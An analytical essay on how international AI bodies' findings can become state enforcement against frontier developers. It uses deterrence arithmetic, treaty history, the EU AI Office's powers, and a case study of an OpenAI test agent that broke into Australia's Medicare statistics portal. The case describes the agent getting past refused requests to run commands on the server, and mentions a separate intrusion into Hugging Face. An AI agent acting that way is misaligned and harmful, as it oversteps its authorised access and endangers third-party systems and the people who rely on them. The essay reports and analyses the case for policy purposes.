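# How an international AI body's findings can be turned into state action against firms in time

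## From detecting a violation to correcting it

International regulation of companies usually works at two levels. An international organisation sets standards and checks compliance, while national governments license firms, fine them, seize their goods and prosecute their managers. Nuclear power, chemicals, civil aviation, merchant shipping and banking all use some version of this split. Researchers and politicians now propose something similar for frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. Under such a system, an international body could learn within days that a developer had broken a safety rule, but the only government able to stop the developer might not act until the damage had happened.

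Monitoring means gathering information on whether a firm or state is following a rule, through reports, tests, audits or inspections. A finding is the monitoring body's formal conclusion that a firm or state has broken the rule. Enforcement means forcing a firm to comply or penalising it, for example with a stop order, a fine, the loss of a licence or a prosecution.

Much of the writing on AI agreements is about monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check where AI chips are and what they are computing, but leaves enforcement out of scope. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checking, from security features inside AI chips to whistleblower programmes. They want verification partly because enforcement cannot be timely without it, but they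 are wary of any checking mechanism that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

Arms control had the same gap sixty years earlier. In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published an article called "After Detection—What?" He thought the debate of the day put great stress on catching violators and too little on what would happen to them afterwards, according to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001).

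### Why an international body can rarely compel a firm

A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, stated this principle in 1927 in a dispute between France and Turkey. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch. The court sided with Turkey, reasoning that the rules binding states come from the states' own free will. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore in Turkey, but it could not have sent police to France to arrest him.

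The law on companies draws the same line. A state may pass laws that govern what its own firms do abroad, but *International jurisdiction law* (Ryngaert) explains that it can enforce its laws only at home and may need the help of other governments elsewhere. An international body has no territory, no police and no licence to withdraw. It has only the powers that states have granted it, and a state need not grant any. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) calls consent the most basic principle of treaty law. Governments will often agree to reports and visits, which require them to give up some secrecy and staff time. Letting a foreign official close a plant at home is a much bigger concession, and few governments have made it.

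Treaties on industry therefore work indirectly. Chayes and Chayes give the example of an agreement to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent. The obligation formally falls on the state, but the emissions come from people generating power and driving cars. The treaty affects them only after the state has passed a law, written detailed regulations and set up an administration to apply them. An international body that finds a company breaking such a rule will normally do no more than write to a government.

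### The steps from detection to correction

Between the start of a violation and its end, someone has to detect it, establish the facts, notify whoever holds the power to act, decide what to do, act, and check that the fix has worked. Correction time is the sum of the delays at these six steps. The arrangement protects people only if

correction time < time until serious or irreversible harm.

Suppose a treaty forbids releasing an AI model until outside testers have checked whether it helps people make biological weapons, and a developer releases one without the test. The case and the numbers are invented.

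| Step | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitors notice the untested release | 2 |
| Establish the facts | The international body hears the developer and issues its finding | 10 |
| Notify | The finding reaches the government of the developer's country | 1 |
| Decide | A minister considers whether to order the model's withdrawal | 120 |
| Act | The regulator issues the order and the developer complies | 3 |
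| Check the fix | Inspectors confirm that no customer can still use the model | 14 |

The process takes 150 days in total, and the model stays on the market until day 136. If a criminal group needs 60 days to get what it wants from the model, the treaty has failed, even though the monitors did their job in two days. The model would have come off the market on day 134 if the monitors had done their job instantly, and on day 21 if the minister had taken five days.

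Any of the other steps can do the same damage. Notification failed in Australia, whose government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. Establishing the facts can take a long time because the accused, or a government that would rather not act, disputes them. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to persuade its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, which damaged American credibility in later cases. Roberts adds that other governments must sometimes find it easier to dispute the evidence than to agree to penalties. Treaty drafters can shorten this step by treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so that a firm gains nothing by stalling. If the last check shows that the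 fix has not worked, the process starts again from the decision.

The time available to correct a violation varies by field. Nuclear inspectors set their schedules by how long a state would need to turn its material into a bomb. Nobody has an equally settled figure for AI, but the pace of the technology gives a rough scale. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time of AI capabilities at about seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. The 150 days in the example are therefore about one doubling in cybersecurity. A procedure quick enough for this year's models may be too slow for next year's, so its designers would have to keep shortening it.

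### When a violation pays

Speed matters once a firm has broken a rule. Whether it breaks the rule in the first place depends partly on what it expects to happen next. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who does not also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. For a firm that weighs money against money, this becomes a short formula. The firm complies if

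p × q × F > G

where p is the chance that monitors detect the violation, q the chance that a state then acts on it, F the penalty and G the gain from the violation. The left side is the loss the firm should expect.

For example, a firm might gain G = $100 million from a violation, face a detection probability of p = 0.8, and lose F = $1,000 million if the state acts on the finding. If the state acts on half of all findings (q = 0.5), the firm's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000 = $400 million, four times the gain, and the firm complies. If the state acts on one finding in ten (q = 0.1), the expected loss is $80 million, less than the gain, and the firm profits from the violation. The break-even point is q = G ÷ (p × F) = 100 ÷ 800 = 0.125. At q = 0.1, better monitoring alone cannot make the violation unprofitable, because even certain detection (p = 1) raises the expected loss only to $100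 million, equal to the gain. With p still at 0.8, acting on two findings in ten raises it to $160 million.

A low q does not require a corrupt or hostile government. Suppose a firm pays a penalty only if the government accepts the finding, decides to act on it, wins in court and collects the money. If each step has a 60 percent chance of success, q is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.13, which is barely above break-even. At q = 0.1, F would have to exceed 1,250 million to compensate. But a government that hesitates to fine an important employer 1,000 million will hesitate more over 1,250 million, so raising F may lower q.

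According to Iklé's 1961 article, a violator hopes to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the other side's reaction. A firm discourages the reaction, and lowers q, by threatening to move its laboratories abroad. It circumvents the reaction by shifting the forbidden work to a subsidiary out of the regulator's reach, and absorbs it if it is rich enough to treat F as a cost of doing business.

The formula has limits that matter more for AI than for most industries. It compares the penalty with the firm's gain and leaves out the public's loss. If the violation lets someone steal a dangerous model or build a pathogen, the fine comes too late to undo the harm. The harm may also far exceed the firm's assets, which cap what any court can collect.

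It also assumes that firms know the odds. A firm acts on its own guesses at p and q, and it may guess badly, or feel so sure its model is safe that it never calculates them. Past inaction shapes those guesses. The US–Soviet treaty limiting missile defences required early-warning radars to be placed along the edge of national territory. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Soviet Union put some radars up to 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. They add that some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet decision to build the next one, at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border.

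For these reasons, regulators need the power to stop conduct as well as to fine firms for it. A stop order limits the harm directly and also reduces the firm's profit from the conduct. Suppose the firm in the example earns its 100 million over ten months, at 10 million a month. An order that ends the conduct after two months leaves the firm with 20 million, and the break-even q falls from 0.125 to 0.025. A government that can stop violations quickly can therefore deter them even if it punishes them much less reliably.

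### The home state's conflict of interest

A firm's home state has the most direct power over it, because the firm's staff, offices and bank accounts are there, and usually its managers too. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay published by Persuasion in June 2026, gives an example from AI, in which the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models of the American developer Anthropic, and the company had to disable both. No international body or other government could have done this so quickly.

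The home state also has the most to lose by acting. It collects the firm's taxes and may regard the firm as a national champion, a company whose success abroad it counts as its own. The same pattern has appeared in competition law for decades. Ryngaert notes that exporting states may tolerate restrictive practices by their own firms as long as these raise national income, while importing states, whose consumers pay the higher prices, act against them.

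In AI the stakes are larger, and the United States and China are rivals. Private investment in AI in 2025 came to 286 billion dollars in the United States and 12 billion in China, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, a Bengali newspaper column from August 2026. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an article in *Foreign Affairs*, writes that each government appears to believe it must outpace the other, and he sees little hope of a binding treaty between them for now. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in both countries were backing away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and can veto it, and that overriding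 a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

The home state can still be useful. Its own citizens live with the risks too, and Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. The export-control episode suggests that the US government moves fast when it sees its own security at stake. Home-state enforcement is weakest when a violation mainly harms people abroad or seems to help the firm stay ahead of a foreign competitor, and an international body exists largely for such cases.

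### Four kinds of link

Designers of international regimes have joined findings to state power in four main ways.

The most common way to turn a finding into a correction is to give the firm's home state a duty to act. The treaty requires each state to police the firms in its territory, so when the body makes a finding against a firm, the firm's government must act on it. That government has the power to correct the firm, but it also has a conflict of interest, and it can meet the letter of the duty with little effort. Chayes and Chayes note that a state may count as "in compliance" once it has passed the laws and set up the administration, but those steps are weak evidence that any company has changed what it does.

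Other states where the firm sells or operates (market states) can close their markets to it without the home state's cooperation or anyone else's permission. Ryngaert shows how the European Union and the United States use imports and services as a basis for regulating conduct abroad, as the EU did when it made foreign technology companies follow its data protection rules. The United States has also enforced international fishery and wildlife agreements this way on its own initiative (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, 1996). For AI, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members make entry to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). But closing a market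 puts pressure on the firm only if the market is large enough to matter to it, and the firm can still train the dangerous model at home. Ryngaert also records the complaint that rich economies use market access to impose their own preferences on poorer ones.

A supranational body can give the firm direct orders, which national courts carry out. The European Union is the main example. Downs and colleagues describe how European law became part of member states' domestic law, so that enforcement no longer depended on one government threatening another. The home government loses its veto over the decision, the step that took 120 days in the invented case. States must give up a good deal of authority in advance, and outside Europe they have seldom been willing to.

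The monitoring body can also refer the matter to a political body. Roberts calls the United Nations Security Council the "court of last resort" for the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Referral can bring more force than any other link, up to sanctions on a whole country, but it leaves the decision to governments that will each consider how the violation affects them. Roberts found that Middle Eastern parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian parties showed little interest in doing so with Iraq. Referral is harder still for AI because the United States and China, the two leading home states of AI firms, both hold a veto in the Security Council.

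### Is enforcement needed at all?

Some scholars think this concern with penalties is misplaced. Chayes and Chayes note that nobody can prove either that states generally keep their treaties or that they keep them only when it suits them. They assume that states tend to comply because they think this is the more useful working assumption. They argue that officials routinely follow rules because reopening every decision takes a lot of time and effort. Governments also spend years negotiating a treaty, so it already reflects their interests to some degree.

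On this view, states that fall short are rarely flouting the law deliberately. The text may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or expertise to do what it promised, or the change may take years. Punishment addresses none of these causes. Sanctions are also costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so governments seldom use them. The sensible response is to manage the problem by clarifying the rule, making conduct more visible, and sending money and technical help.

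Downs and colleagues accept most of the evidence that states comply with treaties, but reject the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who visits concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and if they mostly sign ones that require little of them, they will comply without enforcement.

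Treaties have to be compared by their depth, which is the difference between what they require and what states would have done without them. In a model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so the retaliation has to last longer, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The violator must lose at least as much from the penalty as it gained by cheating, which is the condition in the deterrence formula when p and q are 1.

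Downs and colleagues' best evidence comes from trade. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it, and retaliation follows almost automatically. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments without the stronger enforcement. They also cite a case of plain cheating that the three innocent explanations don't cover. Under the interwar Washington naval treaty, Japan built a battleship 95 percent heavier than it had announced, which ambiguity in the text can't explain.

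The reply has weaknesses too. Measuring depth requires guessing what states would otherwise have done, which Downs and colleagues admit is crude. They also concede that the nuclear and conventional arms cuts at the end of the Cold War look deep and had little enforcement behind them. Their only answer is that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so the comparison may be misleading.

Both sides were writing about states, but the AI problem also involves firms. The management view fits a good part of the chain. A ministry without engineers who can read a technical finding will be slow to decide, and training or borrowed staff would shorten the delay more than threats would. The view fits the leading AI states less well, since they are rich and, on the evidence above, are held back mostly by fear of losing a race. The rules are also deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, because they require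 a company to depart far from what it would otherwise do, for example by holding back a finished model while a competitor is about to release one. Good records of compliance with modest treaties are weak evidence that firms and their governments would keep to such rules without a credible penalty.

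## An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, and the pledges that followed

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. An agent is an AI model that works through a task without a person approving each step. The government's security systems missed the intrusion, and no international body was responsible for looking for such intrusions or telling Australia about them. OpenAI could choose whether to disclose it, and any AI company in the same position still can, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a report in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends. The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, which provide dates for nearly every step of the case.

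### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines in an internal test of its models' abilities. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on the tabled documents. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The agency Services Australia runs this portal, which researchers use to look up aggregate figures on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

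After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, with no account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The test file did no damage, but an attacker would need much the same ability to plant malicious software.

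The harm was small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The model did get aggregate health statistics and internal file names, Information Age reported in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent's contacts with three other government sites looked entirely normal. For comparison, the 2022 hack of the health insurer Medibank compromised personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The reassurances about the OpenAI incident still call for some caution because they rest partly on the company's own review and the government has not released its full report.

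### Ninety-seven days

| Event | Date (Australian time) | Days this step took | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | – | – |
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | by 12 August | 54 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| Services Australia tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 15 September | 5 | Government |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 4 | Government |
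| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 5 | Government |

Australia's cyber centre learned of the breach 88 days after it happened, and the public learned after 97. OpenAI accounts for the first 83 days, up to the email, and the government for the remaining 14. The 83 days are counted with both dates in Australian time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counted 84 because the first reports used the US date of the breach, 18 June.

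The longest delay was the 54 days before anyone noticed the breach, and it ended more or less by luck. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI reviewed billions of its agents' test and training runs and found the Medicare breach among them. Without the July incident, OpenAI might have found the breach much later, or never. The government bears some responsibility too. Albanese said the investigation would look at why its systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

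OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, since the review had found activity on several Australian sites and a false alarm wastes people's time. But Services Australia needed only four days, including a weekend, to confirm the vulnerability from the email. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. It could also have given the warning in person, since Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's digest of press reports.

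The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, in a public mailbox for tip-offs about security flaws. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and missed it the first day. They opened it at 2.12pm on the Friday, 35 and a half hours after it arrived, and began checking the claim in earnest on the Monday. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government's specialists in testing AI models, heard nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

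These delays mattered because the hole in the portal stayed open throughout, and nobody outside OpenAI knew to close it. HeadTopics reports an estimate by Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it has shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. By that estimate, the email's wait in the mailbox alone was too long. The comparison is rough, because the flaw was not public and an attacker would have had to find it independently. But an AI agent had just found it while looking for statistics, so others could have too.

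Most of the Australian debate has been about making companies report faster. A reporting deadline normally runs from the day the company discovers the incident, so even a rule requiring instant reporting would have saved only 29 of OpenAI's 83 days. Shortening the 54 days before discovery requires monitoring the agent while it is running. OpenAI added such monitoring afterwards. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now goes off if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way, and that staff can then stop the training. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), Kwon credited the new system with letting OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours.

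### What Australia could do about it

Australia had no authority where the violation started, because OpenAI tests its models abroad. Australian officials could not go there and stop a test, just as Turkish police could not have gone to France to arrest the officer of the *Lotus*. Albanese complained to Altman directly, set up a task force, and ordered a forensic investigation with the help of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised its own Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

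Albanese also said in September that there would obviously be legal consequences, but OpenAI has faced none so far. Australia's Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence if a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this access, and the agent isn't a person in law. Burke had this gap in mind when he told reporters that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

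The federal police told the parliamentary committee that they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In September the government had promised urgent advice on whether to refer the case to them. It may have been advised that there was nothing to refer, but outsiders can't tell because it hasn't published its review's findings. In the deterrence formula, q (the chance that a state acts on a violation) fell to nearly zero in this case before a court could hear any evidence, even though the government had a written confession.

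On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator. The regulator is to have the power to impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report incidents quickly. The recommendations themselves are less firm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a site that tracks AI incidents, quotes the key recommendation as asking the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

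The timetable has already slipped. In September a junior minister, Andrew Charlton, hoped to introduce bills before the end of the year and pass them early in 2027. As of early December the government planned only to publish details of its national AI standards by the end of 2026 and take them to parliament in 2027. At best, a bill will appear more than six months after the breach.

#### A crime of failing to prevent

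The review also asked officials to explore a new offence for a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct, where the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors don't have to show that the company's directors ordered the bribe or knew about it, and the company escapes liability only if it can show that it had adequate safeguards. If the same approach applied to AI, prosecutors would not have to prove intent. A court would ask whether OpenAI had been right to run an agent with reduced safeguards on the open internet without real-time monitoring, and the alarms it installed later would make that decision harder to defend.

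Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants to go further and make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable. He argues that the companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. His argument concerns F, the size of the penalty, and the problem is worse for Australia than he suggests. A foreign company that finds an Australian fine too high can refuse to pay and give up its Australian customers, so the most Australia can credibly threaten is roughly what the Australian market is worth to the company. Prison for executives would get around that limit only if they came to Australia or their own government handed them over.

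#### Making it pay to own up

A duty to report has a weakness that the Medicare case makes easy to see: the government can't punish a company for hiding an incident that nobody else knows about. Suppose an incident carries a penalty F, and hiding it carries an extra penalty N. If the chance that the government finds out by itself is p, a company that keeps quiet expects to lose p × (F + N). A company that reports loses F for certain. Reporting is therefore the cheaper choice only if

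p × (F + N) > F.

If F is $10 million (an invented figure) and p is 5 percent, N has to exceed $190 million. Even 5 percent may be too high, since the government missed the intrusion altogether. Few legislatures would set the penalty for late reporting at nineteen times the penalty for the incident.

The review recommends protecting companies that report, with safeguards like the "limited use" rules that Australia already applies to some cyber incident reports. The parliamentary committee's final report backs the same idea. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, regulators could not use the information in a compulsory report to apply a penalty, but they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. If an independent investigation succeeds one time in five, reporting costs the company an expected $2 million instead of $10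 million, and N needs to exceed only $30 million. The drawback is that some companies will get off lightly for serious carelessness because they reported it quickly. That trade-off looks worthwhile while p is so low, but less so if monitoring improves.

The committee also wants to raise p. In October, it first proposed that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The final report describes evaluators with "employee-like access" to a lab's systems and activities. Such an evaluator might have seen the Medicare entry in OpenAI's records on 12 August, and might have asked much earlier why nobody was watching the agent. If evaluators raised p to 50 percent in the example above, N would only have to exceed $10 million, even with no protection for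 companies that report.

Evaluators need somewhere to work, and OpenAI's laboratories are in the United States. One solution is to bring the laboratories to Australia. The government is encouraging AI companies to train models there, partly because it expects this to give it more influence over them, and the committee wants security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition. Australia would then have some of a home state's power over the companies, but it would also share some of a home state's reluctance to use that power.

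### Checks by another country's institute

The committee suggests that companies that keep training models abroad meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have compared testing methods and run joint tests on models, including agents.

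The committee wants the network to do more than it does now. To help in a case like Medicare, evaluators from the American institute would have to be inside OpenAI with access to the logs of its internal tests. They would need permission from the US government, and probably from the company, to pass what they saw to Australia. The Australian regulator would then need a law letting it act on evidence its own staff had not collected. The network's founders set it up for technical cooperation, with no inspectors and no right to information about any particular company. The American institute has tested models under voluntary agreements, which developers can decline, and nothing obliges it to tell a foreign government what it learned.

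The suggestion is still worth taking seriously, because the members already know each other's methods and the US and British institutes have had access to unreleased models. The institutes could make a modest addition by agreeing to report any incident that affects another member's territory to that member within a fixed number of hours. But the United States would have to agree to report incidents at its own companies, and its institute would have to work closely enough with those companies to learn about the incidents.

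### Reporting under the Hiroshima process

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a long questionnaire on topics including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, took part in the first round.

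This answers who reports and to whom, and it lets researchers and customers compare companies' answers. However, the OECD doesn't audit those answers, and a company that stays out or answers vaguely loses at most some reputation. The reports are also unsuited to emergencies, because they describe a company's general practice and companies update them about once a year. The code asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents with governments and others, but it doesn't specify which office to contact or set a deadline. OpenAI could have followed the whole code and still sent an email to a public mailbox after 83 days.

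### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, has firmer dates. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have a common standard to apply.

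An outside auditor could have made a difference in August, when OpenAI knew about the breach and Australia didn't, but only if the auditor had a duty to warn Services Australia. Auditors ordinarily report to the company that hires them. No court can fine a company for breaking its promise by missing the dates or ignoring its auditor. The administration has other means of pressure, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic, and a company that embarrassed the president might expect something similar. But the administration would decide case by case, and it might not consider harm to a foreign government's website reason enough to act.

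The Paris Call for AI Safety of 9 November 2026 is also voluntary, so a government in Australia's position cannot enforce it. Albanese had already signed, in September, a joint statement by world leaders urging better safeguards.

A binding rule in the company's home state isn't always better for victims abroad. California's law on frontier developers, which took effect in January 2026, gave them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. A loss of control over a model counted only if it resulted in death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. Even if a developer had reported it, the law did not instruct the office to tell the Australian government.

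### Are voluntary pledges worth having?

The best argument for them is speed. The first deadline under the Accord falls 93 days after the signing, while Australia's legislation will take longer than that just to reach parliament. OpenAI's new alarms were running within weeks of the scandal, with no law requiring them, and the warning to New South Wales came about forty times faster than the one about Medicare. (That is a single case, at a moment when the whole Australian press was watching.)

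Pledges also give outsiders access to things that no foreign government could demand. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own conversation logs, which Australia could not have ordered it to do. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that it had found no similar cases on Australian sites. The most important firms are American, under a president who opposes binding AI rules, so for now a scheme that insists on binding rules may have to do without those firms.

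The weakness is that the company decides what to look for, when to report it and to whom. Nobody in Australia can check Anthropic's answer. The incentives also discourage disclosure. After OpenAI disclosed what it had found, it faced a public rebuke from the prime minister, a parliamentary hearing and weeks of hostile headlines. A company that found the same thing in its logs and said nothing would have avoided all of this, so a system that relies on voluntary reports will miss the companies that stay silent.

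The companies seem to see the problem themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents. One likely reason is that a law would also bind their competitors, so companies that reported honestly would no longer be at a disadvantage. At least for reporting duties, their support weakens the usual argument that governments must settle for pledges because the companies would resist anything stronger. A regulator that can order them to stop would be much harder for them to support.

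## The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Office can already order a developer to take an AI model off the market. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the chapter of the EU's AI Act on general-purpose AI models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. No other supranational body both monitors frontier developers and can compel them to act. The EU has long had similar powers over firms that handle nuclear material, and will soon have them over some banks' money-laundering controls.

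### What developers must do

Article 53 of the Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for regulators, tell businesses that build on the model what they need to know about it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", a class that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must test the models (partly by attacking them), assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the harms include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

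Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could do little more than talk to them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's first tool of choice is still "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The two articles are short, so independent experts drew up a code of practice that spells out how to meet them. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

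### Incident reports

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice turns this into deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
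| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the Medicare portal had been European and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August instead of 10 September. The AI Office would have received the report, but would still have had to warn the portal's owner.

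As in the Medicare case, deadlines don't help while a developer is unaware of an incident. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon in November that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

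Developers also have some room to decide what counts as serious. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before developers have to report it.

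Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes three channels through which other people can alert the AI Office. An anonymous whistleblower tool serves people with inside knowledge, such as engineers and contractors. A second channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its developer of breaking Articles 53 to 55. The general complaints tool is open to everyone, but it excludes breaches of those articles. If an AI agent hacks a company that has no business relationship with the agent's developer, the company therefore has no formal way to complain that the developer neglected its duties, and the AI Office can ignore any letter it sends.

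### From a question to an order

Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel has 60 independent experts, with at most three from any one country, according to the European Commission. In July 2025 the Commission was counting on these alerts to cover the year before its own powers began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for about ten of those twelve months.

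Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. The request must include its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company can therefore delay the process by at least one round of letters.

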